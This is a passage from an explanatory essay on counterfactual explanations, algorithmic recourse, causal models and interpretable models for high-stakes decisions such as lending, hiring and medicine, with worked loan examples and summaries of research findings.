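Diverse counterfactuals give the person several options. Wachter and colleagues run their search from different random starting points and keep the distinct solutions. A later method, DiCE, adds a term to the formula being optimized that rewards differences between the solutions.

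Actionable counterfactuals change only what the person can change. If a system warns a man that he has a high risk of a heart attack, he can't use the information that it would not have warned a woman, even if that is true. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* therefore describes a search method that gives each change a cost and first tries the changes that move the score most per unit of cost. Giving sex an infinite cost keeps it out of the results, so the search looks for changes to things like daily habits instead.

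Feasible changes also differ from person to person. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, distinguish hard constraints, which are inputs a particular person cannot change, from soft constraints, which reflect how difficult the person finds each change. They propose asking people about both before searching for a recommendation, and they tested this with a method that uses a causal model. Hard constraints could make the recommendations much less plausible and less likely to flip the decision. Soft constraints had a smaller effect, but the method still sometimes recommended changing the inputs that people least wanted to change. Including people's constraints also revealed differences between social groups in how difficult and how plausible the recommendations were. A lender that assumes everyone can raise their income would miss that some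 people may have no feasible way to get the loan.

Limiting the search to changes a person can make can also hide reasons for the decision. A search that never changes race or sex will never show that either affected the decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, worry that people could believe factors under their control decided their case when fixed characteristics largely did. A lender could avoid this by running an unrestricted search to explain the decision and a restricted one to give advice.

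### Who chooses

Barocas and colleagues object mainly that the lender has to pick one or a few counterfactuals out of many. The choice depends on how the lender's data happen to be spread, although the distance formula makes it look like a technical matter. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's data make $10,000 equivalent to that year. The two lenders could then give the same person different explanations, and neither scale would reflect how hard it is for that person to earn more or stay in a job longer.

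Choosing which counterfactual to give also gives the lender power. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so a counterfactual has to aim at a loan with a particular rate, and a lender could choose the rate that makes it the most money. An applicant who follows the advice might get an expensive loan without learning that a different change would have led to a cheaper one.

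The obvious remedies have drawbacks. To tailor its advice, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which would seriously intrude on the applicant's privacy. It could instead offer many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, and let the applicant choose. But with enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model, and one of the main reasons lenders like counterfactuals is that they keep the model secret. Wachter and colleagues favour giving several diverse counterfactuals, with a reasonable limit on the number to protect trade secrets. Barocas and colleagues want lenders at least to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

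A counterfactual can be true despite this objection. Both "an income of 1.5" and "an expenditure of 0" are correct, and with two inputs the lender could give both. The difficulty grows with the number of inputs, because the lender then has to leave out most of the true answers.

Advice can also go wrong when raising an input does not always improve the score. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their current job but not those with five or more. Someone advised to stay in their job longer could wait too long and pass the favoured range. Lenders can prevent this by requiring the model's score to move in only one direction as an input rises.

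### Properties that cannot hold together

No method for generating counterfactual explanations can have every desirable property, because some of these properties conflict. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) define nine properties and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible for any method. Their proofs cover models whose inputs each have a finite number of values, such as income bands.

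No method can always find an explanation that lists only values the person does not already have and guarantees a different decision whatever the person's other inputs are. Suppose a lender approves people who have either a mortgage or a car loan but not both, and refuses someone who has neither. Taking out either loan would change the decision, but taking out both would not, so no set of new values guarantees approval. A method can guarantee only that the decision changes if everything else stays the same, which is the condition in Wachter's definition.

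A person's record also does not always contain an item that would alter the decision if it changed in any way. In the loan example, the applicant would still be refused with a slightly higher income, a slightly lower expenditure, or both. "We refused you because of your income" therefore cannot mean that any other income would have led to an approval.

A third result is that no method can always give all refused applicants the same explanation and also ensure that it contains only values that differ from each applicant's own. In the example, an income of 1.5 would be a change for the applicant, but the lender also refuses people who already earn 1.5 and spend 0.6.

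Amgoud and Cooper find that their properties produce five types of counterfactual. Two are necessary reasons, which are parts of the existing record whose change would alter the decision. One of these applies to a single case and the other to everybody who receives the same decision. The remaining three are sufficient reasons, which are sets of new values that would be enough to alter the decision. Nearly all existing methods produce just one of the five types, a sufficient reason for a single case, and three of the types had not been recognised before. Researchers have therefore mostly compared methods that answer the same question.

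### Manipulating the search

A dishonest lender could exploit the way these searches work. Many of them, including Wachter's and DiCE, use hill-climbing, which improves a candidate step by step and stops when no small step improves it. The result may be better than every nearby candidate but far from the best one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models to exploit this.

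Slack and colleagues imagined a lender that wants to favour men while passing an audit. The auditor compares the average size of the changes that refused men and women would need to make to be approved, and looks for a gap. The researchers trained each model together with a small, fixed alteration to people's records. Without the alteration, the search for changes that would reverse a refusal gave similar sizes for men and women. Adding the alteration to men's records made the search find much smaller changes for them. In one illustration, altering a man's age by half a year was enough. On data about loans and violent crime, the alteration made the favoured group's changes 2 to 20 times smaller, and the models lost no accuracy.

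The explanations in this attack correctly identify changes that flip the decision, but they give the false impression that these are the smallest changes available. Neither the applicant nor the auditor can detect this from the explanation alone. Slack and colleagues found that the searches became more robust when they added noise to the starting point, limited the inputs that the search could change, or used a simpler model. Wachter and colleagues had already recommended several random starting points because a search can get stuck even without an attack. An auditor should also use several starting points, and should not treat changes of equal average size across groups as evidence of fairness if they come from one run of one method.

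### Equally accurate models

Even an honest lender could have ended up with a different model, because small changes in the data or training settings can produce models that are about equally accurate but use the inputs differently. A change to an applicant's inputs that flips one model's decision may therefore not flip another's. Researchers call the set of near-best models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

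Suppose the lender learned its rule from past loans, and a retrained model fits those loans almost as well but multiplies income by 0.9. An income of 1.5 now gives 1.35 − 0.5 = 0.85, and cutting expenditure to 0 gives 0.9, so the lender refuses in both cases. To be approved under both models, the applicant would need an income of about 1.67 or a cut in expenditure of 0.6.

Turbal and colleagues' method, ElliCE, finds changes that work for a whole set of models. It approximates the Rashomon set with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on the weights of the best-fitting model, and requires that even the least favourable model in it approve the changed inputs. For a linear model, the condition is:

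θ̂ᵀx′ − √(2ε × x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

The first term is the best-fitting model's score for the changed inputs, where θ̂ is that model's weights, and t is the cutoff. The square root is the most that any model in the ellipsoid could lower that score. It grows with ε, the loss of fit the analyst will tolerate, and shrinks as H grows, because H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move. In tests on several high-stakes datasets, ElliCE produced more robust counterfactuals than competing methods and was ten to a thousand times faster. Its guarantee covers the ellipsoid, which only approximates the real set of good models, and for neural networks the method lets only the last layer vary.

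Robustness matters for advice about the next application but not for explaining a past refusal, where only the behaviour of the model the lender used is in question. A robust counterfactual would overstate the change needed, giving an income of 1.67 when 1.5 would have been enough.

A promise could protect the applicant more simply. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could agree by contract to give the favourable decision to anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set time. Barocas and colleagues describe this more strongly, as a proposal that the law treat counterfactuals as promises. Even a binding promise would not cover an applicant whose spending rose along with their income.

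## Counterfactuals from a causal model: what would follow from a real change

Karimi and colleagues argue that an explanation meant to guide action has to include how the inputs affect one another, as when higher pay leads to higher spending. An input counterfactual gives a set of inputs that would change the decision, but not how to reach them. Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the action that changes the decision with the least effort, instead of the set of inputs closest to the current ones.

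### The cheapest action

The two searches look similar when written side by side:

- **Input counterfactual:** minimise distance(x, x′) over x′, subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- **Causal recourse:** minimise cost(A, x) over A, subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x), where x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here x is the person's actual inputs, h is the decision, and A is a set of interventions. The last formula is Pearl's three-step procedure, with F⁻¹ for inferring the person's unobserved factors and F_A for recomputing the inputs after the action.

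In the loan example, suppose the applicant raises income by δ. Expenditure rises by *a* × δ, so income minus expenditure becomes 0.5 + (1 − *a*) × δ. This reaches the required 1 when δ is 0.5 / (1 − *a*), the solution Plečko and colleagues give.

| *a* | Extra income needed | Income minus expenditure after adding only 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 (approved) |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 (refused) |
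| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 (refused) |
| 1 | No amount is enough | 0.5 (refused) |

When *a* is 0.5, an applicant who follows the input counterfactual earns 1.5, spends 0.75 and is refused again. To be approved, they would have to double their income to 2, which would raise their expenditure to 1. If *a* is above 1, a pay rise leaves them further from approval. Cutting expenditure by 0.5 still works whatever *a* is. The applicant could also earn 0.5 more and keep spending at 0.5, but resisting the extra spending is a second action, and the input counterfactual doesn't account for the effort it takes.

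Ignoring causal effects can also make advice too demanding. In Karimi and colleagues' example, someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 needs salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. Counterfactuals that change only one input give a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in this example save 30 percent of their salary, so a raise to $85,000 would also bring savings to $28,000, which is exactly enough. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the input's range, and by that measure adding $5,000 to savings is about twice as large a change as this raise. In a second example, a team is choosing a site for a rice paddy. Moving 100 metres uphill might lower the temperature by 1°C, so advice to move uphill that ignores this might not improve the predicted yield.

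Karimi and colleagues also tested the method on German credit records. Their model rated a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. Under the input counterfactual, he would have had to wait six years. Under causal recourse, he would have had to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also have shortened the repayment period to 22 months. This required 42 percent less effort. For 50 rejected people, the actions taken from input counterfactuals required on average 39 percent more effort than causal recourse with one type of model and 65 percent more with another.

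Karimi and colleagues prove that causal recourse never requires more effort than a feasible action taken from an input counterfactual, because its search includes that action. Only the size of these reductions in effort is therefore informative, and it depends on equations that the researchers fitted to the data using a causal graph they had assumed. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations.

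Applicants can't directly change their credit score, though it may rise when their savings do. Taking a better-paid job changes two inputs at once, because it raises the applicant's income but resets their time with their employer.

### Getting accepted and becoming creditworthy

The equations in the loan example have no variable for whether the applicant would repay, so they can show what would get the loan approved but not whether the applicant would have become a safer borrower. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) illustrates the difference with car insurance. If defensive drivers tend to choose minivans, a model without data on driving style will predict low risk for minivan drivers. Buying a minivan would then lower a driver's predicted risk without making them drive better.

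In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), the same three researchers call a changed decision "acceptance" and a changed true outcome "improvement". They imagine a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Vaccination affects infection, infection affects symptoms, and the model relies mainly on symptoms. Suppressing symptoms with cough drops is easier than getting vaccinated, so causal recourse recommends the cough drops. The cough drops do change the decision, but the visitors are just as infectious. Among those who follow the advice, the model's accuracy falls from about 95 percent to about 5 percent.

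König and colleagues propose a different condition for the search:

minimise cost(A, x) over A, subject to P(good true outcome | x, A) ≥ γ

The person or the lender chooses γ (gamma), the required probability of improvement. This requirement rules out the cough drops, because only acting on a cause of the true outcome can improve it.

They compared the methods on simulated people in four settings where the true causal model was known. In one setting, an employer predicts programming skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The table gives results for this setting and for a more detailed Covid model, with a target of a 95 percent chance of success for both causal methods. The retrained models used the same data as the original.

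| Setting and method | True outcome improved | Accepted by original model | Accepted by retrained models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: input counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programming: causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programming: improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid: input counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid: causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
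| Covid: improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

The first two methods produced advice to polish a GitHub profile, while the improvement-focused method produced advice to get a degree or more experience. Following that advice was rated as about 100 times as much effort as following causal recourse, but the gap reflects the researchers' choice to count one step in education or experience as 50,000 times as much effort as one more saved code change on GitHub. Where every input was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse did improve the outcome for nearly half of the people who followed it.

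König and colleagues conclude that people who follow advice aimed only at acceptance are unlikely to be accepted once the model is retrained, which is more pessimistic than their own results. In three settings, retrained models still accepted 60 to 86 percent of these people, and in the Covid setting at least 91 percent.

A stronger argument for recommending real improvements is that any accurate model should recognise them, even if the lender later replaces its current one. If a lender recommends a cosmetic change and promises to approve anyone who makes it, it commits itself to wrong decisions. If it makes no promise, applicants may work to meet criteria that change before they apply again.

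However, the applicant's interests may differ from the lender's. Someone who needs a loan this month might prefer the easiest change, and withholding it hides a fact about the model. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model may be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose. To address the problem of secrecy, they separate advice from explanations meant for checking or contesting a decision. If a venue turned someone away because a model associated their country of origin with Covid, they should be able to learn that a different country would have lowered their predicted risk, even though this is useless as advice.

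### When many people follow the same advice

Advice that works for one person can fail when many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that tells rejected programmers either to get a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub. A degree teaches skills, but applicants can use software to generate GitHub activity. If enough of them do, activity stops indicating skill, and the company's next model ignores it and again rejects those who followed the GitHub advice.

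König and colleagues prove that, without unobserved confounders, advice can invalidate itself in this way for only two reasons. Either the advice is to change an effect of the true outcome, such as GitHub activity, or the decision or advice depended on such an effect. The second can invalidate even good advice, as one of their examples shows.

Half of the applicants have a degree, and 55 percent of these are qualified. All of them are active on GitHub, so activity doesn't distinguish the qualified graduates from the rest. Of the applicants without a degree, 45 percent are qualified, and these are exactly the ones who are active. The company accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it rejects only the inactive applicants without degrees. Suppose that all of the rejected applicants get degrees and become active. The degree helps, but it makes only 18 percent of them qualified.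 In the data they look the same as the other graduates. If they make up a fifth of the data for the next model, the qualified share of active graduates falls from 55 to about 43 percent. The new model then rejects all active graduates, including those who had their degrees from the start.

A company could prevent this by leaving effects such as GitHub activity out of its model, but the model might then be much less accurate. König and colleagues also identify common types of causal equations for which acting only on causes is safe. In their simulations, improvement-focused advice remained valid after retraining in all six settings. In one setting, which used real college data to predict first-year grades, retraining reduced acceptance by nearly 80 percent among people who had followed input counterfactuals or causal recourse. The researchers had again made effects easier to change than causes,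 so these results show how badly such advice can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) follow the process over many rounds of retraining. They look for a stable model, one that would not change if the lender retrained it on the data its own advice produces. On partly simulated loan data, full retraining quickly reached a stable model when people responded weakly to advice, but never did when they responded strongly. Adjusting the model in small steps made steadier progress. On data from 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, full retraining reached a stable model at every response strength tested. The stable models also made smaller errors than a model trained without accounting for people's responses, and their advantage grew as the responses became stronger. These results assume that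 the lender knows the causal model, including how each input affects the true outcome.

Real improvement may not be enough to get a loan or job if the number available is limited. König and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the cutoff may then rise as more people improve.

### Backtracking: keeping the causal laws

All these causal methods make a hypothetical change by overriding an equation. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops the alternative that Lewis had ruled out, which keeps every equation in force and explains the change by different earlier conditions. In a structural causal model, this means different values for the unobserved factors, which should stay as close as possible to their actual values.

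Let *a* be 0.5, so that the applicant's unobserved factors are U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0. If an intervention had set expenditure to 0, income would have stayed at 1 and the lender would have approved the loan. On the backtracking reading, expenditure would have been 0 but would still have equalled 0.5 × income + U₂, so income, U₂ or both must have been lower. If closeness means the smallest sum of squared changes in the two factors, U₁ falls to 0.8 and U₂ to −0.4. The applicant would then have earned 0.8 and spent nothing, and the lender would have refused the loan.

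This is the wrong answer for someone deciding whether to spend less, because spending less does not reduce their pay. Backtracking suits questions about how things came about. Von Kügelgen and colleagues quote Woodward's view that backtracking matters in diagnosis, while other counterfactuals are right for asking whether one thing causes another. A doctor who wonders what would have been different if a patient's scan had been clear is imagining healthier lungs, not an edited image. Psychologists have found that people switch between the two readings depending on the context.

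"Why was I refused?" can also be a diagnostic question. Starting from an approval and working back with the same measure of closeness gives an income of 1.2 and an expenditure of 0.2. These figures describe how the applicant's circumstances would have had to differ for the lender to approve the application, rather than a plan for the applicant to carry out.

Backtracking rarely has a single answer, because many combinations of earlier conditions could have produced the change. The result therefore depends on how the analyst measures closeness, as it does for input counterfactuals. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* shows that input counterfactuals are a special case of its backtracking method. If no input affects another and each equals its own unobserved factor, the smallest change in the factors is also the smallest change in the inputs. *Causality Without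 Causal Models* (2025) shows that backtracking gives the ordinary causal reading when the analyst holds a suitable set of variables fixed. In the loan example, holding income at 1 is enough.

### Race and sex as variables

The recommendations in causal recourse never include changing one's race. Karimi and colleagues treat race as immutable and also rule out actions on anything that causes it in the model, so birthplace becomes immutable too. A refused applicant may still want to know whether a white applicant would have got the loan. One can use a causal model to answer this by setting race to a different value and working out what follows, but some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that this makes sense.

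Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann set out the objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Modeling an intervention requires assuming that a variable is distinct from its effects, and that one causal link can change while the rest stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Drawing an arrow from sex to these features would be like saying that being a bachelor causes a man to be unmarried. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart similarly argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that social categories often cannot be manipulated in the way a counterfactual requires, so it may be unclear what would make the counterfactual true.

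One reply is that a cause need not be something anyone can change. Pearl argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018) that a model can define a variable's effect even if there is no practical way to set that variable. This answers the worry that nobody can assign people a race, but not the claim that race and its supposed effects are not separate things.

Another reply is to change what the decision-maker perceives. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), though hiring experiments had already used the idea. In one, reported in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up CVs, and those with typically white names drew about 50 percent more calls than those with typically Black names. Kohler-Hausmann responds that such experiments do not isolate race either, because a name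 evokes everything the racial category means to an employer. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow accept that race has many components and suggest studying those that can change, such as neighbourhood or dialect.

The reply about perception seems sufficient for a question about the lender's model, because rerunning the model with a different recorded race answers the question without any theory of what race is. This test misses discrimination through other inputs, such as postcodes, and tracing that discrimination requires a view on how race relates to those inputs. Backtracking doesn't avoid this difficulty because it still treats race as a variable separate from the rest of a person's life, even though it needs no intervention on race.

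The same distinction applies to Wachter's law school example. The network's use of a Black student's recorded race is a fact about the network. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to questions like what that student's exam score would have been if the student had lived as a white person.

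## The case for interpretable models and outcome testing instead

Feature attribution, input counterfactuals and causal recourse all start from a model that is already in use and that nobody can understand. Some critics of this approach would replace the model with one that people can understand. Others would keep it but judge it by the outcomes of its decisions, as researchers judge drugs.

### An explanation as a second model

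*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for interpretable models. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first, as LIME's linear formula does. If the imitation matched the black box in every case, it could replace it. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a person reading an explanation can't tell which group their case is in.

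A model that closely imitates another may still rely on different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear and may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

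An explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same picture, which colour the parts that most affect a model's output. One marks the evidence that the picture shows a husky and the other the evidence that it shows a flute, but the two maps look almost identical.

Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong for some of them. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, reports the reply that the ideal gas law is also unfaithful in its details and still explains how gases behave. An input counterfactual gives the model's own decision on a changed record, so it doesn't imitate the model at all. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is closer to that of Barocas and colleagues, that the lender rarely knows which change would be easiest for the applicant. Rudin adds that the easiest change may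 turn out to be a different one once the applicant tries, for example, to get a pay rise and finds it harder than expected.

Researchers seldom check their explanations. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, a review from October 2026, found that 22 of 59 studies ranked inputs with a post-hoc method. Only one tested whether its explanations were stable or faithful to the model.

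### Points systems and additive models

An interpretable model is usually one whose form is restricted so that people can use it directly, or so that it fits what they already know, for example that a risk should only rise as a certain input increases. Rudin offers no single definition of the term.

A points system is the simplest kind, and doctors have developed hundreds of them by hand. Rudin's example predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for any arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It takes one point away from people aged 40 or over. The total corresponds to a risk:

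| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These percentages come from the formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)). A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1 percent.

A person could have written this table, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM found it in data. It searches for the whole-number points, from −10 to 10, that minimise:

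average prediction error + λ × number of conditions that get points

The second term keeps the table short. In a simpler version that counts wrong predictions, setting λ to 0.01 makes the algorithm add a condition only if it corrects at least 1 percent of the training cases. Searching through whole numbers is much harder than fitting an ordinary formula, but RiskSLIM can handle a moderate number of inputs in minutes, whereas one of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by hand.

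An additive model allows more detail. It gives each input its own curve and adds up their heights:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The rule in the loan example is an additive model with two straight lines, one rising with income and one falling with expenditure. The curves can also bend, so a model that favours medium job tenure, like the one Barocas and colleagues imagine, would have a visible hump in its tenure curve. Additive models also make attribution easy, because an input's Shapley value with independent removal is the height of its curve for this person minus the average height, and nobody has to estimate it.

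Even a large interpretable model can allow short explanations. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one of a long list of rules, such as having both a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts. The lender can show an applicant who meets that rule just the one rule, because it is sufficient for refusal regardless of the rest of their record. That may not be enough to tell the applicant how to get approved, since they would also have to stop meeting any other rules on the list.

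### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a readable model can be as accurate as a black box on data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or blood pressure. In a 2018 credit competition, the scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable additive model won one of the prizes, and according to Rudin it performed as well as the black boxes. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules matched the accuracy of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

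The data for a short model is also easier to enter correctly. If each of 130 entries has a 1 percent chance of being mistyped, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error.

There is similar evidence from medicine. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already use. Rudin helped develop that model, the three-rule list and the FICO entry, so much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers with a strong interest in the method.

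Newer comparisons are less favourable to interpretable models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so the black box ranked 17 more pairs in every thousand correctly. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable. It beat simpler readable models on nearly all its datasets, but on one it only matched logistic regression, a standard linear method. On three datasets it was slightly less accurate than XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but adds that tree combinations like XGBoost generally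 outperform neural networks on such data.

Some models that researchers classify as readable are still hard to read. Many additive models include a surface for each important pair of inputs to gain accuracy. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that these surfaces are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. Koike restricts each surface to a simple hill shape. On six datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted surfaces. Some of the trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding therefore remains even among models that a person could print out.

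These results are compatible with Rudin's claim that a loss of accuracy is not inevitable. Part of her argument is the theoretical point that a large Rashomon set of near-best models is likely to include a readable one. She also thinks readable models let analysts spot and correct mistakes in the data, a benefit that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

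Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A company whose black box has an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for the interpretable model, could argue that this rule doesn't apply to it. A weaker proposal would cover that case by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A court or regulator could then decide whether the extra accuracy justifies using the black box.

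*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reaches the opposite conclusion. It builds predictors from the explanations and finds that they perform almost as well as the black box, so a lender could keep the more accurate model and still learn most of what a readable one would have shown. This is good evidence about explanations on average, but Rudin's worry still applies to individual applicants, who can't tell whether their own explanation is bad.

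### Testing outcomes as medicine tests drugs

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam accept that explanations can help developers audit a system, but not that an explanation can justify relying on the system for an individual patient.

Their main reason is the "interpretability gap". A heat map shows where in an image the important information was, but not what it was. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* gives an example in which a system diagnoses skin cancer and highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that it led to the diagnosis, but the system may have responded to a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same area.

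Ghassemi and colleagues, quoted by Holm, would rely instead on validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible" and on evidence that patients do better and that no marginalised group is disproportionately affected. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because randomised trials have shown they work.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, extend this into a programme for certifying AI systems. Panels of experts would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, document its performance under controlled conditions, and keep audit trails of its accuracy in different settings. The public would rely on certified systems much as patients rely on a prescription because they trust the doctor and the pharmacist. Developers would keep studying how models work internally, but would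 stop presenting the results to users as reasons for decisions.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that post-hoc explanation defeats itself. A complete explanation would make the black box unnecessary, while an incomplete one would need a further explanation of how it relates to the original, and so on without end. The second half of this argument is weak, because people can use a street map that leaves out most of a city without needing a second map to explain it. They are more convincing on the practical point that an expert's approval doesn't make an unfaithful explanation faithful. They don't expect causal methods to solve these problems either, because causal claims depend on assumptions about confounders and measurement that are hard to meet in large neural networks. Their alternative is a roadmap in a position paper, and it still needs the kind of testing they recommend.

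Testing has to take place where people will use the system. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a Google system that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90 percent accuracy, roughly as well as people do. Its developers had trained it on sharp, well-lit, centred images. Many images from real clinics were blurred or dark, and the system was much less effective on them or couldn't read them at all, which made it a burden for the nurses. This failure supports the case for thorough testing, but it also shows that a single accuracy figure doesn't guarantee similar performance under other conditions.

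### What a readable model leaves open

People can read input counterfactuals directly from an interpretable model. The 22-year-old with a score of 2 would score 1 if released at 25, which would lower the predicted risk from 73.1 to 50 percent. Finding this doesn't require running a search, choosing a distance formula or trusting a company that did so.

But the table can't show whether keeping this person in prison for three more years would make an arrest less likely. It records that people released at 25 are arrested less often than people released at 22, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. Rudin accepts that the importance of an input in such a model "does not reflect a causal relationship". *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another readable additive model, warns against treating its learned rules as causal or diagnostic thresholds without checking them with experts in the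 field.

In the loan example, too, the lender's rule is about as readable as a model can be, but knowing it would not prevent a second refusal after a pay rise. The applicant also needs the equation for their own spending, which no lending model can supply.

Sceptics can reply that post-hoc explanations of a black box don't supply causal information either, so its absence from an interpretable model is no reason to prefer the black box. This is true of attribution and input counterfactuals, but it doesn't answer those who defend causal counterfactuals, because their method works equally well on an interpretable model and adds causal information. A lender could use both an interpretable model and causal counterfactuals.

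Readable models have an advantage when a decision-maker has relevant information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. With a points table, a judge could see the omission and allow for it.

### What testing leaves open

If a system is right about 90 percent of patients, doctors can expect ten errors in every hundred, but they don't know which patients it will get wrong or why. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said doctors should know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of the population it was trained on. This would help them anticipate errors, but they still couldn't be sure whether the model was wrong about a particular patient.

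Holm argues that validating an AI system is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. Suppose an opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. The doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why it expects this operation to work better than the alternatives. The example is strong, but a post-hoc explanation might not help her much. A list of the inputs that raised the operation's ranking describes the model. She wants to know why the surgery would work better for her, which is a causal question about her disease.

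Cinà and colleagues reply to the sceptics more directly, arguing that testing and explaining are not alternatives, since every medical AI system should be tested thoroughly anyway. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients, and can soon be out of date. An explanation might reveal that a model is clinically implausible before anyone pays for a trial. They also think the comparison with drugs is misleading. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to understand how the machines can fail, and AI systems can fail when their input data change.

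The interpretability gap is also narrower for some kinds of data. Cinà and colleagues point out that a patient's glucose level, unlike a single pixel, is meaningful on its own. A doctor who learns that a prediction depended mainly on glucose and body mass index can judge whether that is sensible, although the doctor still has to trust that the attribution is correct. Ghassemi's argument relies heavily on images, so it applies less strongly to data like these.

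In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?*, Nigam Shah compares a medical prediction to a weather forecast, which people can use without knowing how it was produced. But he thinks the law should require a causal explanation when a system automatically denies someone a job interview, bail or housing. A person refused by an automated system has no equivalent of a patient's doctor, who can weigh a prediction against other evidence.

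### Images, text and language models

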